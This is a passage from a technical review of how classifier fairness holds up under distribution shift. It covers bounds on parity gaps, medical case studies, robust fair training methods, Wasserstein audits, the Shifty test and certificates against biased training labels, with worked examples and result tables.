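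new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B₀ × |TPR(0) − FPR(0)| + B₁ × |TPR(1) − FPR(1)|.

If the hospital expects the women's base rate to change by at most 0.2 and the men's not at all, the limit is 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is the gap in the table. If both could change by 0.2, the limit is 0.24. The gap reaches 0.24 when one rate rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2. It stays at 0 when both rise by 0.2, but the limit is the same because the formula doesn't account for direction. A more accurate classifier usually has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so its parity gap is more sensitive to changes in base rates.

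For covariate shift, the limit depends on how much each feature profile's frequency changes. Let ωₐ(x) be the new frequency of profile x in group a divided by the old one. Then

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + the sum over groups of √(PR(a) × (1 − PR(a)) × Var(ωₐ)).

In the table, the share of women with a high level rises from 1/2 to 5/6, so ω is 5/3 for a high level and 1/3 for a low one. The variance of ω is 4/9, and the limit is √(0.25 × 4/9) = 0.33, which again equals the true gap. The limit is exact here because the shift affects only the feature that decides who gets a flag. If the women's ages changed to the same extent but their blood levels did not, the limit would still be 0.33, but the gap would stay at 0. For equal opportunity under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues bound how far each group's true positive rate can move and then take the worst combination.

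They tested the limits on US census records of about 1.6 million people, using classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A statistical test suggested that the features shifted more than the label between states, and that the label shifted more than the features within states between 2014 and 2018. For the changes over time, the prior-shift limit exceeded the true change in the parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift limit was useful only for some cut-offs.

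### Tests on medical models

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether fairness carried over in two medical applications. The first was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on US test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian cases.

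The second model used hospital records from Boston to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The training data came from 17,641 patients in general units, and the new population was 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac units, so the gap can stay the same size even when the model favors different groups.

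Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the second model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalized odds gap there to almost zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, however, the adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that such failures are common but not universal. The researchers trained thousands of chest X-ray models on one dataset and tested them on others, measuring gaps in false positive or false negative rates between groups. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and sensitive attribute, they checked whether models that were fairer on the original data were also fairer on the other datasets. The correlation was negative in five combinations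 and positive but weak in three more, while for fluid around the lungs, with age as the sensitive attribute, it was 0.98. In another test, one model's gap between women and men in the rate of being wrongly called healthy grew from 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points at a new site. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

Fairness can also change over time at the same institutions. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 2013 surgical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The training and test data together covered 1.74 million operations. The gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) widened for all three models. For the pneumonia model, the gaps between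 Black and white patients in both measures also widened, but the calibration gap between women and men narrowed because calibration got worse for men.

Davis and colleagues also recalibrated the models whenever overall calibration deteriorated. Recalibration returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size, but it only partly helped the mortality model and did not help the pneumonia model. It also did not close the pneumonia model's racial gap. The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that a single fairness check before use is not enough.

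### Why real shifts rarely fit one type

Changing base rates do not easily explain the specificity results. With a fixed model and cut-off, a pure prior shift leaves each group's specificity unchanged, but in the veterans' data it fell for both sexes in all three models. Something about the healthy patients or their records must also have changed. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a 2025 study of a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, reports a similar result. The model's AUC fell and disparities between subgroups grew when the researchers applied it to veterans, among whom prolonged use is more common. They attribute this partly to the higher prevalence, but prevalence alone cannot change the AUC within a group. Disparities in AUC persisted after retraining.

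Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts are compound, meaning several parts of the distribution change at once. One reason is that a single cause can affect them all. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces different pictures and is more available to some demographic groups, whose members may be healthier or sicker than average. In the intensive care data, the reason for admission influences patients' ages, existing illnesses, treatments and length of stay, but the model's inputs don't include it.

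To find out which parts had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables cause which. For each variable, they reweighted the two populations to match on its causes and tested whether a difference remained. In the skin data, the patients' ages, the prevalence of three conditions among similar patients, and the images all differed. The data met none of the requirements for keeping a fairness gap fixed. In the intensive care data, they found changes in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments, but not in laboratory results or length of stay after accounting for those changes.

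A test can miss a real change because the sample is too small, and the diagram it relies on may be wrong. The limits of Chen and colleagues do not solve this problem either, because adding the limit for a prior shift to the limit for a covariate shift gives a valid limit for both together only if the developer also knows the population after the first shift and before the second. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used.

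## How can training protect fairness when the population changes?

Schrouff and colleagues advise collecting early data from the places where a model will be used. How a developer can use these data depends on whether they include labels. Some methods need no data from the new population.

### Training with unlabeled data from the new population

A bank that opens a branch in another town soon receives applications there, but it takes years to learn who repays. If the mix of applicants differs but applicants with the same features carry the same risk as before (a covariate shift), a common remedy is importance weighting. The bank trains on its old records, weighting each one by how common its profile is among the new applicants divided by how common it is in the old records.

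*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that importance weighting is fragile because a few records with very large weights can dominate the result. It claims that the method's error has no reliable bound even if two populations have normal distributions with the same spread and slightly different means. This is too pessimistic, because a bound requires the average weight in the new population to be finite, and here that average is e^(d²), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. But the average grows quickly, from 2.7 at d = 1 to 55 at d = 2 and 8,100 at d = 3. At d = 2, 10,000 weighted records are only about as informative as 180 unweighted ones.

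Rezaei and colleagues instead set up a game on the new population's unlabeled records. A predictor P chooses each person's probability of a positive label. An adversary Q invents the missing labels, but they must be consistent with the old data. For example, if the adversary labeled the old applicants in the same way, the total income of those who repay would have to match the real records. The adversary must also give each group an estimated share of positive labels. The objective is

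min over P, max over Q: average prediction loss + μ × D,

where D is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, computed as if Q's labels were real. The method searches for the penalty weight μ at which D is zero.

Without the fairness term, the best predictor is a logistic regression whose score is multiplied by the frequency of the person's profile in the old data divided by its frequency in the new data. For an applicant with a score of 2, the predicted probability is 88% if the profile is equally common in both datasets. If the profile is a tenth as common in the old data as in the new, the score shrinks to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. Predictions are therefore close to 50% for people unlike those in the old data.

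Demographic parity needs no labels, so the bank can impose it directly on the new applications. For equal opportunity, the method relies on labels the adversary invents, so a D of zero does not guarantee a small gap once the real labels are known.

Rezaei and colleagues tested equal opportunity on four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, the drug survey and records of irregular heartbeats. They created shifts of three strengths by sampling the old and new populations differently along the first principal component, the combination of features that varies most. They repeated the sampling ten times for each of the 12 pairings of dataset and shift strength, and their method had the smallest average gap in 10 of them. In four of those ten, its prediction error was also at least as low as that of the best alternative.

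The method needs good estimates of how common each profile is, and these were fairly easy to obtain in the experiments. Rezaei and colleagues estimated the frequencies from the first two principal components, one of which they had used to create the shift. Even so, the results on some samples of the drug data were very sensitive to the estimates. On COMPAS, the best μ was close to zero for the larger shifts, so the fairness term contributed little.

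Estimating frequencies becomes harder with many features or few new records. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, avoid this step and use only a small set of unlabeled examples from the new population. Their training objective adds three terms:

- the prediction loss on the old, labeled records
- a weighted measure of how uncertain the model is about the new records
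- the distance between the two groups' internal representations in the new records

They compared this method with several others, including that of Rezaei and colleagues, and report the best trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds.

Havaldar and colleagues also describe how matching the groups' representations can backfire when only one group's features change. In their example, a model predicts clicks on advertisements, and small advertisers are scarce in the training data and change more than large ones. Training may give new small advertisers the same representation as large ones. All the labeled examples with that representation come from large advertisers, so the model has no relevant labels for the small ones. Havaldar and colleagues intend their weighted uncertainty term to help in this situation.

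### Adjusting the data to a new correlation

Sometimes a developer knows the labels and groups in the new population but not the features. A bank might find statistics on how many men and women in a town repay their loans, without seeing any individual's income. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of information to adjust the old data before fair training.

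They describe the link between group and label by the difference in base rates,

c = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0).

In the bank's data, 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, so c = 0.20. If the overall share of positives and the share of each group stay the same, c is proportional to the correlation between group and label. A perfect predictor has a parity gap of c, so achieving parity means giving up more accuracy when c is larger. A model trained for parity where c is large may give up accuracy unnecessarily where c is small, and may still not satisfy parity there.

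The adjustment has four steps:

1. Estimate the new c, with a margin of error, from a sample of labels and group records.
2. Find the shares of the four combinations of group and label that give this c while staying as close as possible to the old shares. The overall shares of positives and of each group may change only slightly.
3. Resample the old records to match the new shares.
4. Apply any fair training method to the result.

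Suppose c is 0.10 in the new town. Men who repaid and women who defaulted each go from 30% of the bank's data to 27.5%, while men who defaulted and women who repaid each go from 20% to 22.5%. The ordinary reweighting described in the first section would remove the association completely, leaving 25% in each category.

Roh and colleagues compared the two approaches in a test population where c was half its training value. They combined each approach with three fair training methods, including FairBatch, which changes how often training uses examples from each group. The table shows the largest difference between a group's positive prediction rate and the overall rate, averaged over five runs.

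| Fair training method | Synthetic: original data | Synthetic: c removed | Synthetic: c matched | COMPAS: original data | COMPAS: c removed | COMPAS: c matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

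Removing the association increased the disparity in all six comparisons, and matching the association to the new population reduced the disparity. On COMPAS, however, matching reduced it by only 0.009 to 0.013, while standard deviations between runs were as high as 0.021. The results for FairBatch on synthetic data are much clearer.

A more realistic test used Adult, from 1994, for training and ACSIncome, from 2018, for testing. Estimating c from a sample of 1,000 new people gave 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. The adjustment still helped, even though the features had changed too. It also helped when the estimate of c was somewhat wrong. On synthetic data where the true c was 60% of its old value, the adjustment improved fairness as long as the developer's estimate was above 30% of the old value.

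The method of Asiaee and Aryan, described in the previous section, has the opposite requirements, since it uses the new population's features and group records but no labels. Both methods work best when the features of people with the same group and label stay the same. Roh and colleagues correct only c, so their method does not change the data if repayment rates fall by ten points for both sexes.

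### When removing group information helps

Learning fair representations requires no data from the new population, but it does require an assumption about it. Training makes the model's internal representation reveal nothing about a person's group, in the hope that any information lost was only a product of bias. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that this cannot help if the population stays the same and the goal is accurate prediction.

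They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have used, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps predict the label in the new population. They assume that ordinary training uses group information only when it improves predictions. An effective representation therefore removes information that was useful on the training data. If the new data follow the same distribution, that information is still useful, so removing it does harm. A representation can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the distribution changes.

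Whether a population change makes fair training worthwhile depends on the cause of the bias. Jones and colleagues distinguish three causes, which the hospital example from the previous section can illustrate.

Removing group information can work well when the bias is in the labels. Suppose the hospital recorded only half of the illnesses among women. Its records show illness in 80% of men with a high blood level but only 40% of women with one. If a model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50% and can infer a patient's sex, it will flag these men but not these women. If it cannot infer sex, and the two groups are the same size, it will predict a risk of 60% for both and flag them all. At a new hospital with accurate records, the model that cannot infer sex has a true positive rate of 0.8 for both sexes, while the other model's is 0.8 for men and 0 for women. Removing information about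 sex does not require removing the blood level, because blood levels have the same distribution in both sexes.

A representation that reveals nothing about sex loses useful information when the illness is more common in one sex in the training data. If 70% of women and 30% of men in that data are ill, then 62% of women and 38% of men have a high level. The level is now a clue to the patient's sex, so the representation must blur it, even though it is the most useful feature. This loss remains even if the illness is equally common in both sexes at the new hospital.

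The third cause is that the illness looks different in the two groups, for example because it raises the level more in one sex. The same feature then carries information about both sex and illness, and training cannot easily remove one without the other.

Jones and colleagues also ran experiments on several kinds of medical data under distribution shift, and concluded that these causal differences affect whether fair representations are valid. They add that a difference in prevalence or presentation may be medically real, in which case it will persist at the next hospital. Deciding whether a difference is real requires medical knowledge as well as data.

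### Fairness under every reweighting

A classifier can lose its fairness even when the new population looks much like the old one. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) showed this with a classifier trained on COMPAS using a standard method that adjusts the data for fairness. The classifier's demographic parity gap was at most 0.02 on the training data. When the researchers reweighted the defendants so that the distribution of each feature by itself stayed almost the same, the gap rose to at least 0.2.

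For example, suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Give each approved man and each refused woman a weight of 1.2, and everyone else a weight of 0.8. The total weight of each sex is still 100, and the overall approval rate is still 50%. But the weighted approval rate is now 60% for men and 40% for women, so the gap has grown from 0 to 0.20.

The proposed method looks for a classifier that is both accurate and fair under all possible weights:

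min over h in H_W, max over w in W: Σ wᵢ × loss(h(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ).

W contains every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and H_W contains the classifiers whose gap is at most ε for every set of weights in W. The method solves this problem with two nested games.

In the outer game, an adversary gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and the learner responds with a nearly optimal fair classifier for those weights. After T rounds, the method returns a random mixture of all the classifiers it found. Its worst-case loss is at most √(2/T) + α above the lowest possible, where α is the error in the learner's responses. With 2,000 rounds, the first term is about 0.03.

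The inner game finds each of those fair classifiers. It keeps the loss weights fixed while a second adversary searches for the weights that make the current classifier most unfair. If the fairness gap under those weights exceeds ε, the adversary adds a penalty for it, and the learner retrains with all the penalties added so far.

The search for the worst weights is difficult because a group's approval rate is a ratio, the weight of its approved members divided by the weight of the whole group. The researchers therefore fix each group's total weight at some value πₐ, which turns the search into a linear program:

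maximize (1/π₀) × Σ wᵢh(xᵢ, 0) − (1/π₁) × Σ wᵢh(xᵢ, 1),

where the first sum covers group 0, the second covers group 1, and the weights in each group add up to πₐ. Computers solve such problems quickly. The method repeats this for a grid of possible totals and for both orders of the groups, then keeps the largest gap.

The paper proves that the inner game converges to a classifier whose gap is at most 2ε under every set of weights. The proof also shows that this classifier's loss is close to that of the best classifier satisfying the fairness constraint. The theorem as printed is stronger than the proof supports, because it states that the loss is close to that of the best classifier of any kind.

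The difference matters because hardly any useful classifier can satisfy this constraint. The adversary may put all the men's weight on one approved man and all the women's weight on one refused woman, which makes the gap 1. A classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions must therefore approve everyone or refuse everyone. A randomized classifier must keep every man's chance of approval within ε of every woman's. With ε = 0.05, the chances of any two applicants can differ by at most 10 percentage points, even if one is far more creditworthy.

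The experiments were much less demanding than the theory. They used four datasets of about 2,000 records each: Adult, COMPAS, a law school dataset and a dataset on crime in US communities. For about 1,280 training records and ε = 0.05, the proof requires over 18 million rounds of the inner game, but the researchers ran five for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds. They tested the classifiers only on weights between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the original, and kept each group's total weight fixed.

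On most of the datasets in these tests, the method's gap grew more slowly with ε than the gaps of three standard fairness methods. Accuracy on the original distribution fell by at most 5% to 10%. On unweighted test data, the method was about as fair as the others, except on COMPAS, where the gaps differed by up to 12 points.

The loss of accuracy is not surprising, at least for demographic parity. With the limited weights used in the tests, an adversary can change a yes-or-no classifier's approval rate r in one group by up to ε × min(r, 1 − r). At ε = 0.2, the bank from the first section, which approves 60% of men and 36% of women, could see its gap rise from 0.24 to 0.39. A classifier can reduce this sensitivity only by approving nearly everyone or nearly no one, or by making its decisions more random. The same formula applies to equal opportunity, with r as the true positive rate, if the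 total weight of each group's positives stays fixed. In that case, a classifier that identifies more of the true positives can also be more stable.

### Changing the model instead of the data

In *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) train a model so that each group's average score hardly changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Their method avoids specifying a set of possible populations.

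Changing a model's parameters can have the same effect as changing its data. Suppose the model's score is θ × income. If everyone's income rises by 10%, the scores change exactly as they would if incomes stayed the same and θ rose by 10%. Jiang and colleagues extend this idea to other models. They first show that moving or altering the old examples can turn one population into any other. They then use a linear approximation to argue that, for any such alteration, some change in the parameters has the same effect on the average loss.

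Their training method starts from the inequality that Chai and Wang used for attacks, which here limits the new parity gap to the old gap plus the changes in the two groups' average scores. An ordinary fairness penalty reduces the old gap. For the two changes, Jiang and colleagues substitute the largest increase in each group's average score that any parameter change of size ρ or less can cause. The full objective is

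prediction loss + λ × (old parity gap + largest increase for men + largest increase for women).

Finding the largest increase exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it from the gradient of the group's average score. This requires two passes through the model for each update instead of one.

The argument does not guarantee fairness in any particular population. A parameter change can match the average loss on the new data without giving each group the same average score. The theorem also does not give the required size of the parameter change, so a developer who thinks incomes may rise by 10% cannot use it to choose a value of ρ.

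Jiang and colleagues also tested real changes over time and between states. They trained models on US census data from 2016 and tested them on data from 2018, and did the same with Michigan and California. The models predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a person had a job. The table gives averages over five runs, with the parity gap between men and women in percentage points.

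| Shift and training method | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Employment: accuracy | Employment: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018, ordinary | 77.8% | 3.26 | 80.5% | 1.07 |
| 2016 to 2018, parity penalty | 77.7% | 2.09 | 80.4% | 0.77 |
| 2016 to 2018, adversarial debiasing | 75.9% | 2.41 | 79.6% | 1.17 |
| 2016 to 2018, Jiang and colleagues | 77.5% | 1.36 | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Michigan to California, ordinary | 75.6% | 5.22 | 79.0% | 0.73 |
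| Michigan to California, parity penalty | 75.5% | 2.88 | 75.3% | 0.42 |
| Michigan to California, adversarial debiasing | 73.4% | 1.04 | 77.6% | 0.61 |
| Michigan to California, Jiang and colleagues | 74.6% | 1.35 | 78.8% | 0.44 |

Their method had the smallest gap in both tests over time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Between states, another method had a slightly smaller gap on each task but was less accurate.

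Jiang and colleagues also created three artificial shifts in Adult. Under the mildest, their method had a gap of 0.44 points, compared with 0.83 for adversarial debiasing and 3.79 for the parity penalty. Under the strongest, its gap was 1.75 points, larger than the 1.28 for adversarial debiasing, although its accuracy was about one point higher. They explain that the linear approximation works only for mild shifts. The artificial shifts may have been a weak test of fairness, since the ordinary model's gap was between 15.1 and 15.2 points under all three.

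### Limiting the promise to changes in group shares

In September 2026, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* argued for considering a much narrower set of possible populations. It defines fairness as stability when the mix of groups changes. STABLE, a training method based on this definition, tries to keep the overall positive prediction rate close to a target t whatever the mix.

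Let Φ(π) be the overall rate when women are a share π of the population. Training limits the average of (Φ(π) − t)² over a range of values of π. This average equals the variance of Φ(π) plus the squared distance between its mean and t. The variance is zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

In the bank's case, Φ(π) = 0.60 − 0.24π. Suppose the target is 0.48 and π is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The average squared distance from the target is then 0.0031, all of it due to the difference between men and women. If the bank approved 30% of each sex, it would satisfy parity exactly, but the average squared distance would be 0.0324 because the overall rate would be too low. A stable overall rate could help a hospital with a fixed number of scanner appointments.

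STABLE first trains 30 logistic regressions on data reweighted to different mixes of groups. It then weights their contributions to the final score to minimize the average of their losses while keeping the squared distance below a limit. The combination can also include models that give everyone the same score, so a solution always exists. With enough data, the overall rate provably stays close to t for every group share in the chosen range.

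The paper contrasts this guarantee with those of broad uncertainty sets. One common type contains all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the training distribution. If women are half of the training data, the set needs a radius of 0.37 to include every population with between 10% and 90% women. But a set that large also allows many changes unrelated to the mix of groups. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of each sex in the training data. The set contains a population, still half women, in which the same classifier approves 90% of men and 10% of women. The worst-case gap in approval rates is therefore at least 0.8, even though changing only the mix of men and women would create no gap.

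STABLE avoids such an empty guarantee by excluding these other changes. This makes its fairness guarantee easy to meet because, as the previous section explained, a change in group shares alone never alters a fixed classifier's parity gap. STABLE mainly adds control of the overall positive prediction rate. The paper acknowledges that Group DRO, another form of distributionally robust optimization, already uses the same narrow set, though it minimizes the worst loss and does not control this rate.

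Real populations differ in more than their mix of groups. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on Californian income data and tested them in 11 other states, with white and non-white residents as the two groups. They gave the three fairness methods in the table the same fairness tolerance of 0.01.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Average parity gap | Largest distance from target rate |
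|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Parity constraint | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Correction after training | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |

STABLE kept the overall rate closest to the target and was the most accurate, but its average parity gap was about five times the tolerance. Correcting the predictions after training gave a smaller gap. A method that can finish without returning a model had the smallest gap, 0.006, but its accuracy was only 65.1%. On Adult, STABLE lost more accuracy than the other methods when the parity limit was strict.

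### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in the information they need as much as in how well they work.

| Method | Needed from the new population | What the theory promises | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Features and group records | Equal true positive rates under the adversary's labels | Slightly higher error on the heartbeat data |
| Roh and colleagues | Labels and group records for a sample | Training data with the new correlation | Little or no accuracy |
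| *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* | Nothing | A small gap under every reweighting | Up to 5–10% in accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Nothing | No guarantee for a given population | 0.1 to 1 point of accuracy under real shifts |
| *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* | A range of possible group shares | An overall rate close to the target | About twice the training time of a parity constraint on census data |

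The methods' trade-offs are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different datasets, shifts and fairness measures. Their guarantees are also hard to compare. A guarantee for every reweighting seems the strongest, but a classifier can meet it only by treating almost everyone alike. An accurate classifier can meet STABLE's guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover a recession that affects women's incomes more than men's.

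A developer without data from the new population can still choose a sensible uncertainty set by looking at past changes. For example, a bank with 20 branches could measure how much repayment rates and incomes differ between them, then require the fairness gap to stay small under differences of that size. This would protect fairness at a new branch that resembles the others, but not during an event that none of them has experienced.

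Even a small amount of data from the new population can be more useful than a theoretical guarantee. With 500 applications from men and 500 from women in the new town, the bank could estimate its parity gap there to within about six percentage points, without waiting to see who repays.

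## How can fairness under perturbation be certified or tested?

Evidence that a classifier stays fair under perturbation can be a measured fairness gap, a statistical guarantee or a proof. A gap measured on a shifted dataset describes how a single model performs on a sample from one other population. A statistical guarantee uses a sample to support a claim about the population it came from, or about a set of populations, with a stated probability (often 95%) that the sample was not misleading. A proof about a given model or learner holds with certainty for every perturbation in a defined set, but it may cover only one person's prediction.

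### How much a gap moves by chance

Suppose a classifier approves exactly half of all men and half of all women, and an auditor tests it on 100 people of each sex. Each measured approval rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, and the difference between them has one of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. In 95% of such tests, the measured difference is within 14 percentage points of zero. The auditor would find a gap above 5 points about 44% of the time, although the true gap is zero. Measuring the gap to within 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 4,800 people of each sex.

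Equal opportunity is harder to measure because it compares only people with the positive label. The bank's table has 60 such men and 40 such women. The difference in their true positive rates is 0.05, and if the table's 200 applicants were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.22.

In a 2025 audit, *From Fragile to Certified* trained one classifier for each of eight datasets, including Adult, CelebA and HELOC (home-equity credit applications), and measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. It then repeated the test with a newly trained classifier for each sample. The fairness measures varied widely on several datasets, including HELOC.

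### The Wasserstein audit

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving people's features. Effort depends on how many people move and how far. For an exponent q, the distance is

W(P, Q) = (smallest possible average of distance^q)^(1/q).

The audit looks for the worst-case fairness gap in the Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the observed data. For example, if one applicant in ten gains 0.5 standard deviations of income and nobody else changes, the new distribution is at most 0.05 from the old one when the distance has order q = 1, and at most 0.16 when q = 2.

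The audit allows only features to change, not group or label. To find the worst case, it calculates how far each person is from the decision boundary. As in Chai and Wang's fairness attack, the bank's gap grows most when refused men cross into approval and approved women cross into refusal. If each person can move by at most δ (the case q = ∞), and five refused men and four approved women are within δ of the boundary, the worst-case gap is 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.33.

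For smaller q, the limit applies to the average, so a few people can move further. With q = 2, δ = 0.01 and 200 applicants, the squared distances may add up to 200 × 0.01² = 0.02. Moving someone 0.05 to the boundary uses 0.0025 of that total. Eight people could therefore cross and add 8 points to the gap, whereas a limit of 0.01 per person would stop all of them. The audit's algorithm picks the people who widen the gap most with the least movement.

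Small groups again make the guarantee harder to meet. For q = ∞, the audit's simplest bound is the observed gap plus the share of people within δ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 2% of applicants are that close, the added term is 4 percentage points when the groups are equal in size and 20 points when the smaller group is a tenth of the population.

The finite-sample theorem shows that if the sample size N is large enough and δ is above α/√N, then with a chosen probability the worst-case gap in the ball around the sample is at least as large as the population's true gap. This holds for all the classifiers in the family at once, so the developer may choose among them after seeing the data. The constant α depends on that probability and on the number and range of the model's parameters.

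The HELOC experiment described in the first section used δ = 0.01 and q = 2. It supports this theorem because the worst-case gap usually exceeded the true one. But the "true" gap was the gap on the full dataset the samples came from, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a real change in population.

### Choosing the radius

*From Fragile to Certified* recommends a radius of δ + α/√N, where δ allows for the shift and α/√N for sampling error. But the proposition behind this rule shows only that the worst case around the sample is no larger than the worst case around the population at the bigger radius. This limits how overcautious the audit can be. Justifying the rule requires a bound in the opposite direction, on the population's worst case in terms of the sample's.

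The rule is also hard to apply because an auditor must know α. In the HELOC experiment, with 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, the theorem applies only if α is below 0.32, even with no allowance for shift. A model with many parameters could have a much larger α.

For the shift itself, an auditor can measure the distance between populations from different years or branches, separately for each combination of group and label. What a radius means depends on how the features are scaled. If income is measured in standard deviations of $20,000, a radius of 0.1 allows everyone's income to change by $2,000. When many people are close to the boundary, even a tiny radius can increase the gap a lot, so reporting only one radius can be misleading. For q = 2, the increase in this case grows at least about as fast as δ^(2/3) for small δ. An auditor could instead report the worst-case gap at several radii,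 along with the largest radius at which it stays within the tolerance. The bank's managers could then judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

### Returning a model only if it passes

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, made a statistical test part of training. Their method, Shifty, trains a candidate model on one part of the data. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness in a new population, and returns the model only if the bound is within the tolerance. The new population may have a different mix of some demographic attribute, but the developer must know the new proportions exactly or within a range, and the distribution of the data within each category of that attribute must stay the same.

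For demographic parity, the test is useful mainly when that attribute is not the sensitive one, because changing only the group shares does not change the parity gap.

Passing requires a lot of data. Suppose the bank uses a one-sided 95% upper bound to test whether men's approval rate exceeds women's by more than 5 points, and both rates are near 50%. With 100 people of each sex, the bound is about 12 points above the measured difference, so even a model with no measured difference fails. With 1,000 of each, a model passes if the measured difference is below about 1.3 points.

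When no model passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which uses the same type of test for the later effects of decisions, counts this answer as fair. An algorithm could then meet its guarantee by never returning a model. The paper therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if a useful fair model exists, the probability of returning a fair one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. Until a model passes, the bank still has to decide on loans, and its old procedure may be less fair than the rejected model.

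The 95% applies to all runs, including those that return nothing. If an algorithm returned a model in only 10% of runs, half of those models could be unfair without breaking the guarantee.

In the previous section's census comparison, Shifty had the smallest gap but low accuracy. In other tests in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, it found no solution in up to five of the ten runs per setting. The averages exclude those runs, so they describe only the models that passed.

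### Certificates for biased training data

The audit and Shifty both assume the recorded labels are correct. Certificates for biased training data can show that wrong records could not have changed a particular person's prediction. A prediction is certified if training on every dataset within a stated amount of error would have given the same prediction.

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) shows how to determine exactly whether a linear regression model's decision could change if k training labels were wrong. A person's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. To find the worst case, the method flips the k labels that move the score most towards the cut-off. Suppose an applicant scores 0.58, the cut-off is 0.50, and the four most influential labels can lower the score by 0.030,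 0.025, 0.020 and 0.015. Three wrong labels can lower the score only to 0.505, but a fourth can lower it to 0.490, so the approval is certified for three wrong labels but not for four.

Decision trees are harder to certify because a changed record can alter the tree's structure. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) tracks every split the learner might choose and a range for the share of positive labels in each branch. If four of the five people in a branch have a positive label, and the fifth person's negative label may be wrong, the share is between 0.8 and 1. The whole range is above one half, so the prediction cannot change. The method also covers missing and fake records, but its ranges can be too wide, so a prediction it fails to certify may still be robust.

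The table shows the percentage of test predictions that each method certified against wrong labels.

| Model and dataset | 0.1% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, COMPAS | 96.2% | 72.8% |
| Linear regression, census income in Wisconsin | 91.1% | 50.7% |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | 71.5% | 3.0% |

The tree results may be lower partly because of the wide ranges, so the table does not prove that trees are more fragile.

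Certification rates also differ between groups. When 0.4% of the COMPAS labels (about 18 records) were in doubt, the tree method certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. Meyer and colleagues found that the tree's best split separates outcomes more cleanly for White women. They also altered the data at random and found that more predictions changed for Black people, so the method alone does not explain the difference.

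The assumed type of label error also affects the results. When only the negative labels of White people could be wrong, the differences between groups almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest rate. When only the positive labels of Black people could be wrong, a wide gap opened at higher error levels, and from 1.1% upwards the method certified 32.9% of predictions for White people and none for Black people.

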